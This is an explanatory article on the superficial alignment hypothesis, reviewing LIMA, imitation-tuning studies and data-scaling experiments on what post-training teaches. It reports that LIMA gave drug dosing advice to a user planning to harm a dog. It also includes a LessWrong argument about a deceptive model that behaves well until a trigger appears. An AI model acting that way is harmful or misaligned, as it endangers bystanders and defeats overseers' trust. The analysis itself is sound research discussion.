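# The superficial alignment hypothesis: does alignment change a language model's style but not its knowledge?

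## What the hypothesis says about pretraining and alignment

Developers build an AI assistant such as ChatGPT in two broad steps. They train a language model on an enormous body of text, then train it again, far more briefly, to reply usefully to people. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in the first step, and the second only determines the form of its replies. Zhou, Liu and colleagues named the hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023), where they argued against the then-common practice of tuning models on millions of examples and human judgements. If they are right, anyone with a strong pretrained model can cheaply turn it into an assistant. But if models also learn things in the second step, a developer who skimps on it will end up with a less capable assistant.

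### From raw text to an assistant

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares this output with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it) to make that token slightly more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens for a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes in full. Facts, grammar and arithmetic all affect which token comes next, so a model that predicts text well has to learn a good deal of each. The model that pretraining produces is called a base model.

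A base model continues text, and it treats a question as more text to continue. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it treats the request as a line from some random webpage and looks for the pattern. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes several such failures. A French prompt for a short story about a time-travelling frog produced three requests for other stories. A question about the purpose of a list in some computer code produced four multiple-choice options. A question about why one should eat socks after meditating produced another question about socks and its answer, then a further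 question and answer. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they warn that GPT-3 does better when the prompt puts it into a question-answering mode. Still, each reply would make sense as the continuation of some document, and exam papers and lists of writing exercises are common on the web.

A failure of this kind need not reflect a lack of knowledge. In a lecture accompanying the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a large Meta base model with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona in the same year. All three facts are correct, but the model does not stop after answering the prompt.

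Alignment tuning is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Ouyang and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For the Moon-landing request, a contractor writes a good reply in words a child could follow, and the model trains on the request and reply together. The objective is still to predict the next token, but the text now consists of requests with proper answers. The SFT data contained about 13,000 prompts.

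The next stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces several replies to the Moon-landing request and a contractor ranks them. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such rankings to predict which reply people will prefer. The first model then writes replies to new prompts, and the training program adjusts that model's weights to favour replies that the reward model scores highly. RLHF grades a whole reply, unlike SFT, which corrects the model token by token. According to Axios, the finished system, InstructGPT, answered the Moon-landing request with a plain sentence about people who went to the Moon and sent back pictures. Contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. The smaller model's replies were more useful to the person asking, though it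 presumably did not know more than the larger one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now a routine stage, replaces the human judge with a program that checks the answer. If the request is for the sum of the first hundred whole numbers, for example, the program rewards replies that contain 5,050. RLVR doesn't suit the Moon-landing request, because no simple program can tell whether an explanation suits a child. Ettinger and colleagues trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 by SFT, then by direct preference optimization (a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model), then by RLVR, and they report gains at each stage. All training after the base model, whatever its aim, is called post-training.

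In 2022, the stages after pretraining used relatively little computation. Ouyang and colleagues put the computation for the largest GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a million billion operations a second for a day), against 4.9 for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) used figures like these to argue for an early version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, more than a year before *LIMA*. It says that tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out through prompting. The reason it gives is that a process using under 2% of pretraining's computation and data has limited room to teach anything new. That argument depends on the share being small, which is not true of every model. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues count about 9 days of post-training in a total of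 56, although the 9 days include repeated runs to find good settings.

### Mid-training blurs the line

Whether a model learned something in pretraining depends on where pretraining stops. Zhou and colleagues could assume two stages, training on raw text and then tuning. The pipelines of 2025 and 2026 have a stage between them, mid-training, which keeps the next-token objective but switches to selected data. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024 and notes that it has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, and intermediate in length, that adds specialised material such as code, mathematics and instructions to the general text.

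Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. They called the result a base model only after a further stage that taught it to handle long documents. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the checkpoint released as "Base" also comes after both mid-training and long-document training, while the model fresh from its 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining has a separate name. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, went through about 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training, including records of AI agents at work in the chat format that the finished assistant uses. Even the pretraining data contained a collection in the style of SFT. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), much of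 what coding models used to learn in very long SFT runs can move into mid-training.

The hypothesis risks becoming true only because of how developers divide training into stages. Suppose a developer has a million worked solutions to mathematics problems. If the model improves by training on them during SFT, the improvement counts against the hypothesis. If the developer moves the same file into mid-training, the same improvement counts in favour of the hypothesis because the "base" model now has the skill, even though the model learned it in the same way.

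How much this matters probably depends on what the file contains. Liu and colleagues gave small models different mid-training mixtures and then fine-tuned them all in the same way. In their largest model, including code in the mixture cut the prediction error on Python programs after fine-tuning from 2.17 to 1.89, while general instruction data did not change it. When they fine-tuned on the *LIMA* examples instead, no mixture changed the error by more than 0.006. This suggests that mid-training teaches skill in a subject much more than it teaches a model how to respond like an assistant, and the hypothesis attributes such skill to pretraining. However, the largest model had only a billion weights, and instructions made up only 5% of their mixture, so the result may not apply to a pipeline like *K2-Horizon*'s.

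### The definition and its three claims

In Zhou and colleagues' formal definition, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Text on the web comes in many formats, such as quizzes, forum quarrels, lecture notes and patient answers to strangers' questions, and a base model gives some probability to all of them. On this account, alignment trains the model to give the patient answers consistently. Citing earlier work, Zhou and colleagues add that if alignment is mostly about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model, and they tested this with 1,000 examples.

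The paper also states the hypothesis in weaker forms. Its introduction says that alignment "can be" a simple process of learning style or format, which a single well-behaved model would be enough to show. The abstract claims that pretraining supplies almost all knowledge, but doesn't mention capabilities. Later writers have stated the hypothesis more strongly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) drops the "almost" and claims that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability that the model never acquired in pretraining. People who disagree about the hypothesis are therefore often arguing about different versions of it.

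The hypothesis contains three claims. The knowledge claim is that alignment adds almost no facts, and the capability claim is that it adds almost no skills. The small-data claim, a corollary, is that a small set of examples is enough to align a pretrained model. One of these claims can be true while another is false, yet people often cite evidence for one as support for another.

In the sample that Ouyang and colleagues print, GPT-3 replied to the question about the list in the computer code with multiple-choice options, but they report that it does answer the question about half the time. So the base model already had the skill, and tuning made it reliable. How much tuning that should take is a separate question. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of equation in one attempt out of ten, and developers need 50,000 worked examples to raise this to nine out of ten. The capability claim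 would hold, since the model could already solve such equations, but the small-data claim would fail, since 50,000 examples is not a small set. Conversely, if a few dozen sentences were enough to teach a model the name of a newly elected mayor, the tuning set would be small, but the knowledge claim would be false for that fact.

The *LIMA* training set contained roughly 750,000 tokens. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, the SFT stage alone used 330 billion, largely for long tasks in which the model operates software and searches for information. Developers who use that much data plainly do not think a small set is enough for such work, but the token count doesn't show whether the training added new skills or made existing ones reliable.

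### What the definition leaves open

Part of the disagreement is over terms. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" all lack precise definitions, and that supporters and critics have each interpreted them to suit their own position. Critics assume that a model which already has a capability should reach its best score after very little tuning, so they count a score that keeps rising as evidence against the hypothesis. Supporters can reply that the model already had the capability but it was hard to elicit. Both sides could cite the imaginary equation-solver above, which is right in one attempt out of ten, because "capability" could mean either that the model can do the task at all or that users can rely on it to. "Knowledge" is similarly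 ambiguous when a model gives a fact under one phrasing of a question but misses it under another.

"Format" may be the hardest of the three terms to define. A bulleted list is a format, but it is less clear whether working through a problem step by step before answering is one too. It looks like layout on the page, yet it can determine whether the answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues wrote many of their sample replies so that each acknowledged the question before answering it. They found that this consistent format generally improved performance, and guessed that it helped the model form a chain of thought. If a format can make a model reason better, the boundary between style and ability is not where the definition assumes. Refusing a harmful request is also hard to classify as format, since it concerns what the assistant will say at all.

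In the hypothesis, "alignment" means alignment tuning, the training that makes a model into an assistant. In AI safety, the word usually refers to whether a system acts as people intend, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" instead to avoid confusion. Zhou and colleagues had instruction tuning and RLHF in mind. Later writers have each had to decide whether the claim should also cover RLVR, which came into general use afterward and aims more at correct answers than at pleasing ones.

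There are three competing views of what post-training does. The first is that the base model already has the knowledge and skills, and alignment teaches style by selecting a manner of reply. The second is that fine-tuning builds ability, so a tuned model can do things its base model could not. The third is that post-training makes existing ability easier to reach, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure by the length of the program needed to get a given score out of a model. A person can hold parts of more than one view. For example, according to Manning, the publisher of his textbook, Lambert compares post-training to a Formula 1 team finding more speed in a fixed chassis, but also calls the superficial alignment hypothesis misleading.

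## The case that alignment teaches style, from a model tuned on 1,000 examples

The view that alignment mainly teaches style rests largely on one experiment. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples of good replies, and had people compare the resulting model, LIMA, with the leading assistants of April 2023. They argued that a thousand examples can cover very little of what people might ask about, so if the tuned model does well on subjects missing from the examples, it must have learned about them in pretraining. One test prompt asked for a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin attacking a Californian power company. No training example resembled that task, but the model produced a routine about rate rises, executive pay and solar panels.

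This argument is good for facts but weaker for skills, because a thousand examples could teach a general habit, such as planning an answer before giving it, that improves replies on many subjects.

### An earlier result on facts and formats

Zhou and colleagues support the small-data claim by citing *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), which compares the value of more training examples with that of a bigger model. Kirstain and colleagues trained 7,680 versions of T5, an older Google model. The versions had between 77 million and 3 billion weights and were trained on between 32 and 2,048 examples of each of twelve tasks.

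Extra examples barely helped when the model had to answer trivia questions from memory. Increasing the number of examples from 32 to 2,048 changed the score on TriviaQA by less than two points. Enlarging the model from 250 million weights to 800 million roughly doubled the score, and enlarging it to 3 billion roughly doubled it again. But extra examples helped a great deal when the task supplied material such as a passage to quote from or a list of options. On a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the 800-million-weight model rose from 65% to 85% with more examples. GPT-3, with over 200 times as many weights and no more than 64 examples in its prompt, scored 77.5%.

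Kirstain and colleagues then removed the options from three multiple-choice tests, and most of the benefit of extra examples disappeared. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Micronesia can rule out the famous capitals, Rome and Tokyo, and guess between the other options, Yaren and Palikir. Without the options, it needs to have learned that the answer is Palikir. They conjecture that a few hundred examples can teach a strategy like elimination, which transfers from one question to the next, whereas learning one fact doesn't help a model answer questions about others.

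The trivia result supports the knowledge claim. The yes-or-no result fits the hypothesis less well, because fine-tuning improved the model's score by 20 points. If a strategy for answering questions counts as a capability, a paper that Zhou and colleagues cite for the small-data claim is also evidence against the capability claim.

### A thousand replies in one voice

Zhou and colleagues took 400 of their examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and half of those 400 came from its scientific and technical sites. Another 200 were how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 were stories and poems from a Reddit forum for creative writing. They took 50 from an academic collection of language tasks and wrote the last 200 themselves. The wikiHow articles are so long that they make up nearly half of the set's tokens.

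"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" chose its training replies for style as well as quality. It kept only Stack Exchange answers of moderate length with a score of at least ten, and dropped any written in the first person or referring to other answers. It also changed "This article" to "The following answer" at the start of wikiHow articles. The prompts covered many subjects, but the replies all sounded like the same helpful assistant. This approach makes sense if tuning teaches style and pretraining has already supplied the knowledge.

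LIMA was trained with ordinary SFT for 15 passes through the data. The usual automatic check on progress, how well a model predicts text it has not trained on, was misleading because LIMA got worse at predicting unseen Stack Exchange answers while its own replies improved. Zhou and colleagues therefore judged the model's replies to 50 prompts held out from training and picked a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes. The paper describes LIMA as using no human preference modelling, which is true of the training, but human judgement decided which version was used.

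### What the raters preferred

The test set had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by a separate group of the paper's authors from those who wrote training prompts. The two groups had been in contact, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the training and test prompts share some assumptions as a result. For each prompt, crowd workers compared LIMA's reply with another model's and marked which was significantly better, or that neither was.

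The five other models were Alpaca 65B, OpenAI's DaVinci003 and GPT-4, Google's Bard, and Anthropic's Claude. Alpaca 65B was the same LLaMA base model tuned on 52,000 examples, and DaVinci003 was trained with RLHF.

| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither significantly better | Other model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
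| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The paper's abstract reports that raters preferred LIMA's reply or judged the two equal in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003. The figure for Claude is 46%. The 43% against GPT-4 consists of 18% wins and 25% ties, so raters preferred GPT-4's reply in the other 57%.

Alpaca is the most informative comparison because it started from the same base model as LIMA. It was tuned on 52 times as many examples but lost to LIMA twice as often as it won. So a small, carefully chosen set can beat a large, careless one, though a large and careful set might do better than either. The other four models differ from LIMA in both pretraining and tuning, so the ratings can't show whether GPT-4 won because its base model knew more, as the hypothesis would predict, or because 1,000 examples are too few.

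Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's replies themselves, judging 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 failures. Most of those prompts had the same general format as something in the training set, so they put together 20 prompts that did not. Of the replies to these, 45% were excellent and 20% failed. These rates are close to the first results, but with only 20 prompts, each reply accounts for five percentage points.

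The safety result is weaker. The training set included 13 harmful or hostile prompts, each with a reply that refused at least part of the request and explained why. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA replied safely to 80%, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a drug and gave dosing guidelines. Zhou and colleagues found that it was more likely to fail when the bad intent was implicit, so 13 examples may have been enough to teach the model what a refusal looks like but not when to give one.

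### Varying the data

To find out which properties of the training set mattered, Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion weights, on different sets and had ChatGPT rate the helpfulness of its replies from 1 to 6.

Diversity seemed to help. A model tuned on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, which cover all sorts of questions, did significantly better than one tuned on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways too. Quality also helped, since filtered Stack Exchange answers beat unfiltered ones by half a point. Adding more data didn't help, and grades stayed flat as the filtered set grew up to sixteenfold.

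The flat line in grades as the training set grows is the paper's most direct evidence for the small-data claim, but the grading scale limits what it can show. Under its instructions, ChatGPT could give a 6 only to replies that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. The instructions covered relevance, clarity and detail, but didn't tell ChatGPT to check the facts. The grades could easily have stayed flat even if the larger sets had taught the model more facts or made its reasoning more accurate.

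The experiment with dialogues is more persuasive. Each of the 1,000 examples consisted of one prompt and one reply, and in 6 out of 10 longer conversations LIMA failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the set and tuned the base model again from the start. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Six examples with demanding layouts had a similar effect. After training on them, the model could write a marketing plan with all the sections a user asked for, though the training data contained no marketing plans.

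Zhou and colleagues argue that the model acquired the ability to hold a conversation in pretraining and that the 30 dialogues brought it out. This is more plausible than the model learning the skill from 30 examples alone. The test was small, though, since the research team held and graded only ten conversations. It also covered a skill that is common in web text, so it is weak evidence about rarer skills.

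### The LessWrong critique

Soon after the paper appeared, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, called it misleading. The post's author had wanted the hypothesis to be true, because developers might then be able to build a safe and competent adviser by pretraining on the whole internet and tuning on a curated set of safe, competent answers. The post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* (2023), argues that the experiment doesn't support that hope.

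The main complaint is that the paper reports no benchmark tests, because users care whether a chatbot's code runs or whether it could pass a law exam, and asking people which reply they prefer is a poor way to find out. One commenter argued that human ratings are better than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and many tests are badly designed. Another pointed out that alignment training doesn't usually raise scores on tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The hypothesis predicts this, so Zhou and colleagues could have tested the knowledge claim directly by giving LLaMA such a test before and after tuning. An unchanged score would have supported the claim.

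The post also objects that "equal or preferred" is a flattering statistic. Its author estimated win rates without ties by assuming that raters who chose neither reply still leaned slightly one way and that preferences follow a bell curve. On that estimate, LIMA wins 29% of the time against GPT-4, 45% against Bard and 64% against Alpaca. A commenter gave the best reply, which is that GPT-4 was the strongest model available and an unfairly hard opponent for a model like LIMA. Zhou and colleagues also charted the full breakdown and stated that GPT-4 and Claude generally did better. The criticism of the abstract is fair, but a 29% win rate against GPT-4 doesn't refute the hypothesis, which doesn't imply that LLaMA knew as much as GPT-4.

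According to the post, the purpose of RLHF is to make harmful or false replies rare, and average preference doesn't measure how often they occur. A chatbot that gave slightly better answers but abused its user one time in ten could still win LIMA's comparison. The post is only partly right about the purpose of RLHF, because the contractors who ranked replies for InstructGPT were also teaching it what people prefer. But its point about rare failures is sound, and Zhou and colleagues concede that an unlucky sample or hostile prompt can often produce a weak reply.

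Four of the 10 malicious prompts in the safety test broke LIMA, so the post is wrong to say that the researchers, who chose most of the test prompts themselves, showed only that they could not break their own model. The post also raises a more serious problem, which is that the researchers ran the safety prompts only on LIMA. Without results for Claude or GPT-4, we can't tell whether LIMA's 80% was good for 2023.

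The last objection is theoretical. A base model has learned to imitate every kind of writer on the internet, including deceptive ones. Fine-tuning on good examples can't rule out a deceiver who behaves well until some trigger appears, because the examples could have come from either that deceiver or an honest writer. In a thread headed *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a commenter replied that the hypothesis never promised to eliminate bad replies. The post's author answered that the objection was to the small-data claim, but conceded that Zhou and colleagues never say what counts as "sufficiently" tuned, so replying safely 80% of the time might be enough for them.

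If this argument works, it works against SFT on any amount of data, because a patient deceiver could have written a million good examples as easily as a thousand. The post's author accepts something close to this, and says that RLHF can in theory escape the problem because it makes the model something other than a predictor of text. The author also assumes that if the small-data claim is false, the whole hypothesis is false, but the capability claim could still be true.

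### Copying ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether this worked in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which reported benchmark results in the same month as the *LIMA* paper. They collected roughly 87,000 examples of ChatGPT's replies, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. They then tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, on up to 150 million tokens of these replies, about 200 times as much text as LIMA's training set.

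About 70 crowd workers compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best model's replies as equal or better. But the models did no better than their base models on any of the benchmarks, which covered exam questions, programming and factual recall. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20 before tuning and 15 after, against 31 for ChatGPT. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data didn't.

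The models had learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time and the most heavily tuned model 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of replies that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues show two answers to a technical question about reinforcement learning, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model. Both open with an overview, list the differences and close with a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitation model's is completely wrong.

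This is better evidence for the hypothesis than anything in the *LIMA* paper, because fine-tuning changed the style of the replies almost completely and left the models' knowledge roughly unchanged. Gudibande and colleagues draw the same conclusion, that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities and that a modest amount of fine-tuning trains the model to extract what it already knows. They suggest that open developers work on better base models.

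But the study also undermines the evidence that Zhou and colleagues relied on. Crowd workers who lacked the expertise or time to check answers gave high marks to confident, well-organised ones that were wrong. LIMA's results came from the same kind of comparison, so they are good evidence that people liked its replies but not of the model's knowledge. Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge, but GPT-4's ratings in the imitation study followed the same trends as the crowd workers', which makes the agreement less reassuring. LIMA's replies may have been accurate, but nobody checked them systematically.

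A change in style can also change a benchmark score meant to measure knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues scored Natural Questions by exact match, so a correct name inside a chatty sentence can count as wrong. They attribute the falls in score to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests, so the drop from 20 to 15 probably doesn't mean the model forgot a quarter of the facts. When they tuned the same model on 6,000 short trivia questions with ChatGPT's answers, it scored 27. Some of that gain may come from learning to answer in a few words, but the study doesn't separate this from learning new facts.

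Later work with stronger models supports the same conclusion. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) describes tuning several base models on answers from a much larger one, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This helped with writing and reformatting, but the differences between the base models remained. For example, a version of Llama with extra pretraining on Japanese text did best on humanities questions in Japanese.

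### Small sets on newer base models

LLaMA is out of date, and newer base models may respond differently to a small training set. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest check in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*. They fine-tuned twelve base models of around 7 billion weights, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, on ten datasets. Most runs used 1,000 examples, and they scored the results on twelve benchmarks.

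At equal size, LIMA's carefully chosen examples gave no substantial gains over a random 1,000 from Alpaca or from UltraChat, a large collection of machine-written conversations. This casts doubt on the importance of careful curation, which Zhou and colleagues had emphasised. There was more support for their claim that a small dataset is enough, because Harada and colleagues gave three of the models 20,000 examples instead of 1,000 and found no consistent advantage in accuracy. The comparison with LIMA isn't perfect, because most of the benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics or code, while Zhou and colleagues chose their examples to produce replies that people would like. Harada and colleagues also removed overlong examples before training, which may have excluded some of LIMA's wikiHow articles.

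Datasets that the base model could already predict well tended to produce the largest improvements, which also fits the hypothesis. Predictability mattered more than whether the data resembled the test. If fine-tuning worked mostly by adding new knowledge, one might expect unfamiliar data to be more useful. The finding is a correlation across a small number of datasets, so it is suggestive at best.

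Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, tuned the base version of Qwen 3 8B on a full cleaned-up Alpaca set and, separately, on 100 examples chosen from it at random. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges replies against those of a reference model, the win rate was 12.16% with the full set and 12.00% with the random 100. The full set scored higher on a collection of standard benchmarks, averaging 42.58 against 40.80. Choosing the 100 examples by more careful methods raised the win rate to as high as 15.60% but left the benchmark average at about 41.

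Tuning on a hundred examples matched tuning on the full set on preference but scored under two points lower on benchmarks. That gap could reflect skills that the extra data taught, or just more practice at producing answers in the form the tests expect. Swift and Psounis don't report scores for the untuned model, so it is hard to judge how much either set contributed. A base model that had already seen instructions in mid-training would also need less tuning than LLaMA did. Swift and Psounis ran the same comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and UltraChat, and the full set again led on benchmarks, 26.85 to 24.13. The win rates were 0.31% for the full set and zero for the random hundred, too low to compare preference.

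## The case that fine-tuning builds ability, from scores that keep rising with data

Most of the evidence so far comes from having people or models judge which reply is better, or from tuning a model on general conversation and testing it on something else. Neither method gives fine-tuning much chance to teach a skill. A fairer test would tune a base model on one skill, such as arithmetic word problems, mark its answers right or wrong, and repeat with more training examples. If tuning teaches only format, the score should jump over the first few hundred examples, as the model learns the format, and then level off.

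Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) ran this trial at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the result. Scores kept rising as they added examples, and their paper, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, concludes that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". Whether that conclusion is right depends on what improved as the scores rose.

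### Four skills and up to 10,000 examples

Raghavendra and colleagues used base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, because developers had probably already tuned the assistant versions on the same skills. They tuned the smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples of one skill, stopping when the examples ran out. They also tested each model untuned. They did fewer runs with larger models, which had up to 70 billion weights, because of the cost.

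The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with 7,500 training examples. One asks how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold them to 48 friends in April and sold half as many in May. The answer supplied with the problem splits it into two smaller questions, works out 24 and then 72, and ends with a marker and the final number. The multi-step questions needed facts as well as reasoning. One asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. A model has to identify her as Shirley Temple and then recall that Temple was Chief of Protocol. The training set for this task had 2,700 questions, of which 900 were multi-step and 1,800 needed only a single step.

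The coding test ran the model's programs to see whether they worked. The instruction-following test checked requirements that software can verify, such as the number of paragraphs. For instruction following, Raghavendra and colleagues compared training on Conifer, whose prompts combine multiple constraints, with training on Dolly, whose prompts are ordinary requests such as how to start running.

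### A law with a ceiling

The scores fit a power law, score = a × D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and a and b are constants that Raghavendra and colleagues estimated separately for each model and skill. Doubling the score requires doubling the data b times.

For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so the formula gives a score of 19.47 × D^(1/7.66) percent for D training examples. That is 48% with 1,000 examples and 62% with all 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies the score by about 1.095, so a model at 40% would rise to about 44%. Doubling the score takes roughly 200 times as much data.

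The table applies the same formula to each skill, using the published constants for Llama 3 8B. The scores are points on the fitted curves, so they differ somewhat from the measured scores.

| Skill and training set | Score at 100 examples | Score at 1,000 examples | Relative gain from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 35.5% | 48.0% | 9.5% |
| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | 20.9% | 28.1% | 9.3% |
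| Coding (StarCoder Self-Align) | 33.0% | 36.4% | 3.0% |
| Instruction following (Conifer) | 45.7% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Instruction following (Dolly) | 38.5% | 42.9% | 3.3% |

No test score can follow such a law indefinitely, because it cannot exceed 100%. The mathematics curve for Llama 3 8B reaches 100% at about 278,000 examples, and the one for Llama 3 70B at about 30,000. The formula also wrongly gives every untuned model a score of zero. It describes only the range between these extremes, and each curve is fitted to about half a dozen points at most, so another curve that rises and then flattens might fit equally well. For the multi-step questions, the formula gives 28% at 1,000 examples, but a model that Raghavendra and colleagues tuned on that many scored 36%. That test had only 100 questions, so some of the difference is probably noise.

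If scores keep rising well past the first few hundred examples, that counts against the hypothesis, even if the rise doesn't follow an exact law. Mathematics scores clearly do keep rising, and leaked test questions don't explain it, since Raghavendra and colleagues saw a similar trend on GSM1k, a private set of comparable problems. The case is much weaker in coding, where scores rise only from 33% to 40% as the data grow a hundredfold, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues would have predicted.

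The quality of the examples mattered too. On the fitted curve, 1,000 Conifer examples give a higher score than 10,000 from Dolly, probably because the Conifer prompts contain the kind of constraint the test checks. This may explain why Harada and colleagues found no consistent benefit from increasing their training sets from 1,000 examples to 20,000. If extra examples help mainly when they train the skill being tested, more general conversation would do little to raise a mathematics score.

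Even the mathematics curves show how much scores depend on pretraining. Llama 2 7B scores about 22% after fine-tuning on all 7,500 examples, while Llama 3 8B already scores 36% after 100. Raghavendra and colleagues report that the curves for different models never cross. Fine-tuning raised scores a lot, but in this comparison it didn't make up for a weaker base model.

### The same number of examples, spent two ways

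In a second experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 examples from the *LIMA* paper and, separately, on 1,000 examples of the skill being tested. Because the two sets were the same size, any difference in the results had to come from the examples' content.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | Judge preferred LIMA-tuned | Judge preferred task-tuned |
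|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

GPT-4o judged the answers, using the same instructions that Zhou and colleagues had given their judge. In mathematics it nearly always preferred the less accurate model, which was right only a third as often as the other. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that a judge can favour a chatbot's style even when the mathematics is poor. The more accurate model was trained on GSM8K's answers, which are terse and mechanical, and this probably counted against it. On the multi-step questions the judge did prefer the more accurate model, so preference is sometimes a good guide to accuracy, but a developer with only the preference scores wouldn't know when to trust them.

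The imitation study by Gudibande and colleagues had already cast doubt on LIMA's preference ratings. The same problem appeared here in a newer base model fine-tuned on LIMA's own training set.

It is less clear that the mathematics examples built an ability that the LIMA examples left out. They gave the model practice at word problems, but also taught it to split each problem into steps and finish with a single number. LIMA's examples came mostly from question-and-answer sites and how-to articles, where few replies look like that. The 32-point gap could come from skill, a more suitable layout, or both.

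### Which mistakes went away

Raghavendra and colleagues tried to separate format from reasoning by looking at mistakes. They compared four versions each of Llama 3 8B and 70B: untuned, tuned on 100 examples, tuned on 1,000, and tuned on the full set. They had GPT-4o check each version's wrong answers for format and reasoning errors and, in mathematics, for arithmetic errors. One answer could contain several kinds of error.

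Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the data grew. After 100 examples, the layout was right but many of the answers were still wrong, so a developer who only glanced at the replies might think fine-tuning was complete.

As further support, Raghavendra and colleagues report how closely each kind of error tracks the total number of mistakes, using r², which is 1 when two quantities fit a straight line exactly and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. For Llama 3 8B in mathematics, r² is 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for format errors. The difference is small, and the figures appear to rest on four versions of the model. Total mistakes and format errors both dropped when the model was trained on its first 100 examples, and with so few points, that one drop is enough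 to produce a high correlation. The gap is wider on the multi-step questions, with 0.99 for reasoning errors and 0.83 for format errors, but the same doubt applies.

The measure is also somewhat circular. GPT-4o received only wrong answers, and the prompt for finding reasoning errors in mathematics labeled the answer as incorrect. An answer that shows its working and reaches the wrong number nearly always contains a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic. Reasoning errors would therefore closely track total mistakes whatever fine-tuning does.

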